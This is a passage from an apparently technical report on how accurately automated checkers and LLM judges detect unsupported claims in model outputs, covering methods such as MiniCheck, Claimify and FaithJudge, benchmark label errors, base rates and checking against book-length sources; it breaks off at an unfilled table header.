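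FActScore, which Min and colleagues also published in 2023, checks smaller claims. The test texts are biographies written by language models. A model splits each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and the checker compares every fact with Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that pass. This gives partial credit and shows which detail is wrong, but it takes a lot of computation. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) note in *MiniCheck* that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts. Checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

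### Training a checker to combine sentences

Tang and colleagues wanted a small model that could check a whole sentence at once, even when its support was spread over several source sentences. Existing training sets had few such cases, so they used GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, to generate more.

A language model first splits the claim into atomic facts, though this claim is simple enough to count as one. For each fact, GPT-4 then writes two sentences that support it only when combined, such as "The plant had nine leaks in 2025" and "Inspectors traced three of the 2025 leaks to worn valves." Next, it writes a document that includes both sentences but doesn't state the fact itself. The document and claim become a training example labeled "supported".

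To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of the two sentences. If the new document leaves out the total of nine leaks, a reader can't tell whether three is a third. GPT-4 checks that the remaining information doesn't entail the fact before the example goes into the dataset. For claims with several facts, the researchers also pair the new document with shorter claims. Only the shorter claims that omit the affected fact are still supported. The model therefore sees the same claim with different labels depending on one sentence in the document, so it can't do well by judging the topic or wording alone.

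Documents written by GPT-4 may differ from real ones, so a second method starts from human-written text. It cuts a document into three chunks and has GPT-4 summarise each in one sentence. It then deletes source sentences one at a time, checking after each deletion whether the summary sentence still has support. It also compares each summary sentence with the other two chunks, since they may repeat the same information.

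The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples that earlier models had gotten wrong, taken from an existing entailment dataset. The best MiniCheck model came close to GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost, and it was trained on far less data than AlignScore. MiniCheck scores a claim against each document separately and takes the highest score. It can combine sentences within a document, but it can't combine facts from different documents unless the documents are joined first.

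### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM judge needs no special training. The prompt contains an instruction, one or more source passages and a claim, and the model returns a verdict such as "Supported" or "Unsupported". To get a numerical score, Hu and colleagues used the probability that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to its verdict. A verdict of "Supported" with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, and a verdict of "Unsupported" with probability 0.9 scores 0.1.

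Chen and colleagues varied five choices in how they prompted the model: whether to include the source, whether to highlight evidence in it, whether to ask for reasoning before the verdict, whether to ask for a number or a yes or no, and whether to average five replies or use one. Asking for reasoning first lets the model combine passages or do a calculation before it answers.

A prompt can also include context that older NLI models handle poorly. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, labelled by hand whether 80 claims followed from their source sentences. GPT-4o, whose prompt also included the surrounding text and the user's question, produced labels that differed from theirs on 5 claims. An NLI model's labels differed on 12 claims in its better configuration and 32 in the other.

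Adding worked examples to the prompt can make a language model a better checker than an instruction alone. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models with and without nine hand-written examples. The examples helped 11 of the 12, and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, did best overall when given them. The researchers suspect that an instruction alone can't cover all the edge cases, such as whether a rounded number counts as supported.

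Running a large judge on every claim takes a lot of computation, so researchers have kept improving small checkers. Seo and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck did much worse than o1 on claims that needed several steps of reasoning. Training it on artificial multi-step examples narrowed the gap without harming results elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat prompted language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation. The language models they tested were mainly open-weight, and they split answers into simple claims before scoring them. These results suggest that a small checker is enough for a simple claim paired with the right passage, but a claim that combines evidence may need a stronger one.

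Other systems use a language model to split the answer into claims and a cheaper model to score them. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such checker. It also tests existing methods on correct answers and four increasingly inaccurate versions of each. Methods that split the answer and checked each claim reflected the decline in accuracy better than prompts that asked a model to grade the whole answer. The test compared answers with a correct reference answer, so it is only indirect evidence about checking against source documents.

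### How to split an output into claims

A checker can only judge the claims it receives, and there is no single correct way to split a text into claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more for 48 of those 66. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state's ban and also the claim that California exists.

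They suggest three requirements instead. The claims should follow from the original text, cover everything in it that can be verified, and include enough context to get the right verdict. Their system, Claimify, uses a language model in three stages.

In the selection stage, the model removes opinions and other content that nobody can verify. If nothing remains, it drops the sentence.

In the disambiguation stage, Claimify looks for words or grammar with more than one meaning. In "They will update the policy next year", readers need to know who "they" are, which policy this is and what year the writer means. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both areas or that each benefited in one. If the context says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces water use on farms, most readers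 would choose the second meaning, so Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

In Claimify's decomposition stage, the model writes separate claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets are useful because an error in the bracketed text may come from Claimify rather than the original output.

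On 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, compared with 89% for DnD, another splitting method. The remaining 11% of DnD's claims could lead a checker to judge something the answer didn't say. VeriScore, a third method, also reached 99%, but its claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details. Claimify's covered 88%, which still left 12% of them unchecked. An overseer should also see a list of the sentences that Claimify dropped as ambiguous, because they are unchecked too and their lack of clarity may itself be a fault.

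An extracted claim can look complete even when it is missing context. For example, a splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. If a search then finds Smith opposing healthcare regulation, the checker may wrongly reject the claim. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore test whether adding the full context changes the verdict or the evidence behind it. About 81% of Claimify's claims passed, only slightly more than the 78% for the other methods.

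Context missing from a claim matters less once the checker has the right passage. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 add missing context to claims from seven datasets, which changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. None of the checkers became more accurate on average. The passage apparently gave them enough information to interpret pronouns, but a search engine has to find the passage without that information.

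### When splitting helps and when it harms

Hu and colleagues tested three methods of splitting text into smaller claims, using checkers of different strength and searching for new evidence for each claim. On single sentences from Wikipedia, FActScore's method raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 55% to 57% but lowered MiniCheck's from 80% to 71%. On longer ChatGPT answers, the same method lowered GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65% to 58%.

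They explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, with k₀ for the original text and k₁ for the smaller claims. Let e be the error rate from searching for evidence once, and E the combined error rate from splitting and from many searches. Splitting helps when

A(k₁) × (1 − E) > A(k₀) × (1 − e).

As an invented example, suppose e is 0.05 and E is 0.15. Splitting helps a weak checker that is 60% accurate on whole sentences and 80% accurate on small claims, raising its result from 0.57 to 0.68. A strong checker that goes from 88% to 92% drops from 0.84 to 0.78, because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the added errors. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E directly, but their other results fit this explanation. On one-sentence inputs, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. On nine-sentence inputs, it rose from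 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Some of the added errors arise because splitting loses the connections between facts. One input in their study was the claim that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens and deported 118 because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The splitter produced one claim about the visas and another about the deportations, so the checker never tested whether Khan's criticism was the reason. In another case, the splitter changed the false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank into a statement that they did not. A checker would accept the corrected claims and so pass the false original. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o review and repair the FActScore-style claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers recovered from 58% to 67%.

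Whether splitting helps also depends on finding the right evidence for each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved results only when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence, and that giving every part the same evidence sometimes made results worse. Tang and colleagues kept the source documents fixed and found that splitting changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered their best model's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

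Leaving claims whole can also cause errors. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that checkers tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of those parts. The best claim size therefore depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes a small model that learns how finely to split claims for the checker it is paired with. A reasonable approach is to check whole sentences with a strong checker and split those that fail or have several parts, since splitting can show which part is wrong.

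### What makes a claim hard to check

Some claims are hard to check even with the right passage, including those that involve arithmetic. The false claim "leaks fell by a third" is as close in wording to the leak source as the correct "leaks fell by a quarter", so a model that relies on similarity would give both nearly the same score. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims involving numbers, reports better results when software breaks each claim into questions about its parts. Rounding is harder to settle, because whether a source supports a rounded figure depends on how much precision the reader needs. Seo and colleagues give the example of a source with a figure of 1000.3 and a claim of 1000.

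A statement can be impossible to check when it's unclear what a pronoun refers to, as in "This is not considered overpopulation", from the datasets Seo and colleagues collected. They removed about 42% of their examples because the statement was ambiguous or unverifiable by itself, so their results apply to clearer claims than a checker would often be given in practice.

Negation is especially difficult when the source doesn't use the word "not". Tang and colleagues give an interview in which one speaker says that airlines blame weather and labour problems, which they call beyond their control. Another replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both, but the second speaker accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. To catch the error, a checker has to work out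 which of the two excuses the speaker rejects.

Differences in background knowledge cause disagreements that a better model can't always resolve. In another of Seo and colleagues' examples, whether the source supports a statement depends on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to the football club Manchester United. A language model connected the two names and accepted the statement, but an annotator who didn't follow football might have rejected it. A model with more background knowledge can fill more of these gaps without showing that it has done so. The instructions for a checker therefore need to specify what knowledge it may assume, just as guidelines for human annotators do.

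## How accurate are the automatic checkers, and how do we know?

Researchers test a checker by running it on claims that people have labelled and counting how often the verdicts match. The main collection is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from 11 existing datasets for their MiniCheck study. Each item contains a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document fully supports the claim. The claims come from summaries of news and meetings, long answers to questions, chatbot replies and Wikipedia articles. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets, so guessing would score about 50%.

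*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-examined five checkers on this collection. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, both averaged about 77%. Their scores ranged from about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialists' questions, to just under 90% on Reveal, which tests steps in a model's reasoning.

Newer checkers do better. Seo and colleagues took up to 100 items from each of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets, added items from three other benchmarks and corrected some of the labels. They scored checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, on a 100-point scale. On the LLM-AggreFact items, OpenAI's o1 scored 90.9 when its prompt included worked examples, and MiniCheck scored 86.7. On CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and structured data, o1 scored 78.5 and MiniCheck scored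 60.0.

The newest checker in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, so today's best models probably score higher. But the newest models that wrote the text in LLM-AggreFact, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023, and current models may make errors that are harder to spot.

### Errors in the human labels

A checker also loses points when it is right and the label is wrong. To find such cases, Seo and colleagues started with 1,749 items from the 14 benchmarks, split about evenly between supported and unsupported claims. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) checked every item. For about 40% of the items, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the reasoning behind each differing verdict covered the whole claim, fit the verdict and was sound at each step.

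Five of the researchers examined the remaining 344 items by hand. Two of them judged each item, and they initially agreed only 52.4% of the time. After a second round, they concluded that 117 items (6.7% of the original 1,749) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68, the models were wrong, most often because they had missed a detail in the claim or misread the evidence.

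| Kind of ambiguity | Share of ambiguous items | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document gives a surname and the claim gives a full name. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A key phrase has more than one reasonable meaning. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The claim rounds a figure in the document. |

The other 2.5% fit none of these categories. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the checkers. The results shown here are for checkers with no worked examples in their prompts.

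| Checker | Macro F1, original labels | Rank | Macro F1, cleaned set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck's score rose, but it fell from second to fifth because other checkers' scores rose more. With about 1,590 items left, the half-point gap between MiniCheck and fourth place is too small to show which is better, but its four-point gap to o1 is probably real.

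Four language models had picked out the suspect labels, so the cleaned set could favour them. Seo and colleagues guarded against this by leaving the four out of the ranking and having people make the final decision on each suspect label. This removes the most direct bias, but some may remain. The researchers saw a model's reasoning as they judged each item, so they may have been influenced by it, as the TREC assessors may have been by GPT-4o's labels. They also examined only labels that at least one of the four models disagreed with. A wrong label that only MiniCheck contradicted stayed in the data and counted against it. Models that resemble the four, such as o1, may therefore have gained more from the cleaning.

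Against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 on the ambiguous items and MiniCheck 30.9, both well below what guessing would give. The same selection helps explain these scores. An item could only enter this group if a language model had disagreed with its label, so language models were bound to do badly on it. Seo and colleagues suspect another cause, that the benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently.

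Most of the suspect labels were "unsupported", so some of the claims that lenient checkers seemed wrong to accept were in fact supported or debatable. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the items first. But Gharsallah and colleagues report similar evidence from TRUE, a 2022 benchmark whose creators examined 80 items that their three best checkers had all gotten wrong and found annotation errors in 35.

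Labels may be even harder to get right for research reports. For *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark of claims from reports by deep research agents, experts reviewed and revised the labels over several rounds. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%, and the researchers concluded that experts are better at auditing labels than at producing them in one pass. The project's checker reached 83.4% accuracy on the finished benchmark, 14.3 points above the best earlier checker built for such reports and 24.9 points above the best traditional one.

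On the cleaned set, adding Seo and colleagues' nine worked examples to the prompt raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7, GPT-4o's from 83.3 to 87.3 and the small Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.2 to 73.9. Using four other sets of nine examples changed GPT-4o's score by less than a point. The examples also made GPT-4o stricter about ambiguous claims. Depending on the kind of ambiguity, it accepted 56% to 67% of them, down from 83% to 91% without the examples. The prompt can therefore change how many errors a checker reports in the same text.

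### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy even if one misses many unsupported claims and the other raises many false alarms. Godbole and Jia measured both kinds of mistake. In the table, "caught" is the share of unsupported claims the checker flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of supported claims it flagged. They counted one dataset's four parts separately, which gives 14 datasets.

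| Dataset | GPT-4 Turbo: caught | GPT-4 Turbo: false alarms | MiniCheck 7B: caught | MiniCheck 7B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal (reasoning steps) | 84% | 8% | 85% | 6% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (interview summaries) | 41% | 4% | 53% | 8% |
| ExpertQA (specialist answers) | 53% | 32% | 67% | 47% |
| Average of all 14 | 66% | 12% | 69% | 16% |

On ExpertQA, the two checkers have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but MiniCheck catches more unsupported claims and wrongly flags almost half of the supported ones. Each checker's error rates also differ greatly between datasets, so its results on one kind of text don't reliably predict its results on another.

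The two checkers also often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one checker were flagged by both. A developer who uses only one checker to study a system's errors may get a misleading idea of what usually goes wrong.

All the checkers relied heavily on how closely a claim's wording matched the source. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with the source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that shared few words with it. A checker may therefore accept a summary that copies a sentence but changes one detail, and reject an accurate paraphrase.

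Splitting the source into pieces also causes errors. When Godbole and Jia made MiniCheck read documents in 500-word chunks, it accepted fewer claims, especially those whose words came from different chunks. For claims from Wikipedia with long source documents, it accepted 63% of the supported ones, down from 84%. The problem gets worse with book-length sources.

Some apparent errors arise because human annotators and checkers have different information. AttributionBench, published by Li, Yue and colleagues in 2024, is a similar collection that also combines several datasets. Godbole and Jia report that its creators traced many of the checkers' errors to this difference. If an annotator can open a whole web page while the checker gets only an excerpt, they may disagree even when both judge correctly from the text they have.

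### Locating errors and grading their severity

A verdict on a whole answer doesn't show the reader which part is wrong. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, tested whether language models can locate unsupported content. Human annotators labelled over 1,000 examples. The dataset describes each error in free text rather than only marking words, because some errors don't correspond to a particular phrase. For example, a summary might put two accurate statements in an order that wrongly suggests one event caused the other.

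The best of four large models reached an F1 of only 0.67. If its precision and recall were equal, a third of the errors it reported would be false alarms and it would miss a third of the real ones. The models often flagged details that the output had left out, despite instructions to check only what it stated. They also had trouble with true statements that were missing from the source, apparently because these matched what the models had learned in training. Checkers are therefore weak at detecting correct facts that a model has added from memory, which is a common kind of error.

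Another way to test a checker is to introduce errors deliberately, so that nobody has to label them afterwards. Gharsallah and colleagues produced the increasingly inaccurate answers described in the previous section by having a language model alter correct answers to 100 questions in four steps. In an answer about US Independence Day, the first step moves the date from July 4 to August 5, the second changes the year from 1776 to 1781, and the last changes the country from which the US gained independence to Spain. A good checker should give each version a lower score than the one before.

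Kendall's tau measures how consistently the scores fell as errors were added, and would be −1 if they always fell. Tau was −0.86 when Llama 3.3 70B graded whole answers, and −0.94 when it only split the answers into claims and a small entailment model judged the claims. Since the language model was the same, the difference probably comes from checking claims separately.

Two evaluators compared the altered answers with alterations by a human expert, without knowing which were which. They usually rated both as equally good, but their individual choices agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (kappa of 0.11). The method also can't show whether a checker's threshold is right, because a checker could rank all five versions correctly and still reject the accurate one.

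### Why most flags can be false alarms

Test collections usually contain many unsupported claims, but a report by a good model may contain few. Suppose a report has 200 claims and 5% of them are unsupported. A checker that is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims would give these results on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 9 | 1 | 10 |
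| Supported claims | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Only 9 of the checker's 28 flags are correct, so its precision is 32% even though its balanced accuracy is 90%. This is called the base-rate problem. Because so many claims are supported, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

If 20% of the claims were unsupported, the same checker would raise 52 flags, 36 of them correct. So as models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags will be wrong unless checkers improve too. At the average rates Godbole and Jia measured for GPT-4 Turbo, a report with 5% unsupported claims would get about 30 flags, 7 of them correct.

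The flags are still useful. A person who read only the 28 flagged claims instead of all 200 would find 9 of the 10 errors. The checker is much less useful for passing or failing whole reports. A report with no errors would still get about 20 flags, so a rule that rejects any report with a flag would reject almost everything.

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision more than catching the last error does. If the checker caught all 10 unsupported claims but flagged 10% of the supported ones, its precision would be only 34%. If it still caught 9 but flagged just 2% of the supported claims, its precision would be about 70%.

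### Recovering the true error rate

The checker flagged 14% of the claims, nearly three times the true share of unsupported ones. If we know how often the checker makes each kind of mistake, we can correct for this. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims, q the share that the checker flags, d the share of unsupported claims it catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The flags consist of real errors and false alarms:

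q = pd + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(d − f)

In the example, p = (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true 5%. Godbole and Jia call this method adjusted counts. It estimates how many claims are unsupported but doesn't show which ones.

The correction fails if the error rates on the new text differ from those measured earlier. Suppose the false-alarm rate on this report is 14% instead of 10%. The checker would flag 17.8% of the claims, and the formula would give 9.8%, almost double the true figure. If the rate were 5%, the checker would flag 9.3%, and the formula would give a negative number, which the method rounds up to zero. Differences this large are common. MiniCheck's false-alarm rate was 6% on Reveal and 47% on ExpertQA.

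Chance also affects the estimate for a single report. With 200 claims, the number of flags would usually fall between 20 and 36 even if both error rates were exactly right, so the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Averaging over many reports narrows this range. The formula is also unstable when a checker flags supported and unsupported claims at similar rates, because d − f is close to zero and small measurement errors change the estimate a lot.

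To measure d, people have to label enough unsupported claims, which is difficult when the system makes few mistakes. Godbole and Jia tested this on RAGTruth, a dataset with outputs from six language models. They used human labels for one model's outputs to estimate MiniCheck's error rates, then corrected its results for the other five. On news summaries, when they calibrated on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had only 0.8% unsupported claims, the corrected error rates were off by 66 percentage points on average, compared with 4.5 points without correction. When they calibrated on a Llama 2 model with 9.6% unsupported claims, the average error was 1.8 points.

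Adjusting the checker's threshold worked more consistently. Godbole and Jia chose the threshold at which the checker flagged the same share of claims in the labelled sample as humans did. Averaged over calibration models, this reduced the error in the estimate from 3.9 points to 1.9 for news summaries, and from 14.4 points to 3.4 for answers to search questions. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the errors to 14.8 and 20.2 points. A threshold that gives a good benchmark score may therefore give a poor estimate of how often a system makes mistakes.

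Without correction, checkers can give very different rates of unsupported claims for the same system. Human annotators found that 19% of the claims in one system's interview summaries were unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6% and a smaller MiniCheck model flagged 31%, although their balanced accuracy on that dataset was almost identical. The gap was wider for whole summaries. Annotators found at least one unsupported claim in 49% of them, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged at least one in 19% and the smaller MiniCheck model in 79%.

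A checker can also distort comparisons between systems, because it may raise more false alarms for one than for another. On answers to search questions, people found unsupported claims at rates of 0.6% for GPT-4 and 3.6% for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo, used as the checker, put the rates at 3.2% and 21.0%. It ranked the two correctly but made the gap look about six times as large. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of the pairs of systems it compared, and MiniCheck 7B about 20%. In those cases, the checker either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. Neither checker ranked a significantly worse system as significantly better.

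### How leaderboards rank models

Public leaderboards use checkers to compare how well models stick to a source. Google DeepMind (2024) created FACTS Grounding, a set of 1,719 requests, each with a document that the answer must rely on. Three judge models separately check whether each answer properly addresses the request, so that a model can't score well by saying very little, and whether the document supports everything in the answer. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences. About half of the requests are private, so developers can't train their models on them.

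Google DeepMind (2025) later added FACTS Grounding to a suite of four benchmarks that the data science platform Kaggle runs. In the results published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on grounding, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Grok 4 54.7%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in the suite but did worse on grounding than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies have since released newer models. The margins don't account for the judges' mistakes, which could affect the scores by more than the differences among the top models.

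The software company Vectara has run another leaderboard since 2023. Each model summarises the same private set of articles, and a classifier called HHEM gives every summary a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the leaderboard ranks models by how often they produce one. Vectara argues in its *HHEM 2.1* announcement that LLM judges are slow and expensive, and that using one language model to judge another can create an "echo chamber".

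Vectara later added an LLM judge, FaithJudge, because existing detection methods had limitations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge. Its prompt includes errors that people have labelled in other models' outputs about the same article, as examples of the mistakes that article tends to cause. FaithJudge agrees with human verdicts notably more often than earlier automatic methods do.

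In FaithJudge results from 2025, hallucination rates were 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 26% of the requests in FACTS Grounding, which uses different tasks and counts answers that don't address the request as failures. A model's rate on either leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how often it will make mistakes in someone else's reports. FaithJudge also needs labelled errors for each article. That is practical for a leaderboard that uses the same articles for every model, but a new report on new sources has no such labels.

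## Can a claim be checked against a whole book or thousands of articles?

Most automatic checkers were built for short sources, such as a single news article, but many outputs are based on far more text. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) covers summaries of 26 recent books averaging 121,000 tokens. Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail partly on answers drawn from 1,479 news articles totaling 1.19 million tokens.

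A checker can handle a source this large in three ways. It can cut the source into chunks and compare the claim with every chunk, search for the passages most likely to matter and read only those, or use a model that reads the entire source at once.

### Comparing the claim with every chunk

AlignScore splits a source into 350-token chunks, scores the claim against each one, and keeps only the highest score. At that chunk size, an average book in FABLES has about 350 chunks and the news collection has about 3,400.

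Checking a claim against separate chunks of a book fails when the evidence is spread out. One book summary in Metropolitansky and Larson's tests stated that the novel *Weyward* tells the interconnected stories of three women. No single chunk establishes this, because the links between the women are subtle and appear in different parts of the book. Another summary, from FABLES, described a novel's narrative as non-linear. A reader rejected this because the story is largely told in order, which can't be judged from one page.

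Keeping the highest score also gives a false claim many chances to pass. Suppose a checker wrongly matches a false claim to any given chunk with probability f. If its mistakes on n chunks are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.1% and 1,000 chunks, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

| Number of chunks | Chance of a false match, f = 0.1% | Chance of a false match, f = 0.01% |
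|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 350 (an average book) | 30% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,400 (the news collection) | 97% | 29% |

Neighbouring chunks mention the same people and events, so false matches tend to cluster rather than occur independently, which makes the true figures lower. But chunks about the claim's topic are much easier to mistake for support than unrelated ones, so f will be higher for the chunks that matter most.

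A stricter threshold prevents some chance matches but also rejects more supported claims. When Metropolitansky and Larson tried several thresholds for AlignScore, 0.6 worked best on books and 0.9 worked best on the news collection, as we would expect if more chunks produce more chance matches. Even at 0.9, AlignScore missed 45% of the unsupported news claims and flagged 30% of the supported ones. They also tried averaging the highest few scores instead of using only the top one, but this didn't help AlignScore, perhaps because many supported claims have strong support in only one chunk.

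### Searching for the evidence first

A search reduces the number of chances for a false match, but the checker can't use evidence that the search missed. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six checkers that rely on a search. Their software converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the source sentences whose embeddings are most similar to that of the summary sentence. It adds w neighbouring sentences on each side, scores each resulting snippet and keeps the highest score. The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

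The six checkers were AlignScore, MiniCheck, both versions of SummaC, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore estimates how likely a language model is to write the summary given the source, and UniEval treats evaluation as question answering. The summaries came from three datasets, covering science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and computer science papers. The source documents average 6,000 to 15,000 tokens, which is long for these checkers but much shorter than a book.

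GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to keep its meaning: paraphrasing it, simplifying the sentences, swapping in synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, making it more concise, adding logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. A reliable checker should give the original and the rewrite about the same score. The table shows average scores for the court judgments, where the scores were least stable.

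| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Simplified | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, trained version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

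With a threshold of 0.5, AlignScore would pass an average legal summary in its original wording but fail its paraphrase. MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed much less, except on negated summaries.

The low scores for negated summaries may be correct, because GPT-4o often seems to have changed the meaning. One original summary said a type of neural network learns from observations of fluid dynamics, and the "equivalent" version said it does not. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can contradict the original while the whole summary keeps its meaning, but they had no human labels to test this.

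Wider snippets raised most scores. As w increased from 0 to 2, AlignScore's average for the legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The two SummaC versions barely changed, since they compare single sentences. MiniCheck can also read up to 32,000 tokens at once, and its average of 0.84 in the table comes from runs in which it read the full judgment. Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, though, because a wider snippet contains more of the evidence for a true claim but also more text that could match a false one.

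The study also examined claims that condense a lot of the source. If e is the embedding of a claim and e₁ to eₙ are those of the n source sentences, the claim's density is its average similarity to the whole source:

density = (1/n) × (cos(e, e₁) + cos(e, e₂) + … + cos(e, eₙ))

A specific claim closely resembles a few source sentences, while a general one slightly resembles many. On court judgments and stories, more general claims tended to get lower scores, especially from AlignScore and BARTScore. On the computer science papers, several checkers gave more general claims higher scores, possibly because different papers repeated the same statement. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the drop on judgments and stories comes from checker errors, since general claims may also be wrong more often.

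### How people checked summaries of books

Reading a whole book to check a summary would be too slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. They chose recent books so the models were less likely to have seen them, or discussions of them, in training. Five language models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and explained their choice, with quotations where they could. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200.

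A second reader labelled 115 of the same claims, drawn from two of the books, and agreed with the first reader on 91% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. Readers rated 91% of the claims from the best summariser, Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, as faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and 69% for Mixtral, an open-weight model. Only four of the 130 summaries had no faults.

About 37% of the unfaithful claims directly contradicted the text. For example, one summary described a "brief affair" between two characters who were married. Readers needed indirect reasoning to reject another 50%. One summary said that a character stirred up tensions with a palace servant, but the reader thought the scene showed someone being protective of a friend. One annotator wrote that some claims were so general that 20 or 30 quotations could have supported them.

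Kim and colleagues then tested automatic checkers on seven of the books. They excluded claims that were partly supported or impossible to verify, which left 723 claims, 69 of them unfaithful.

| What the checker read | Model | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
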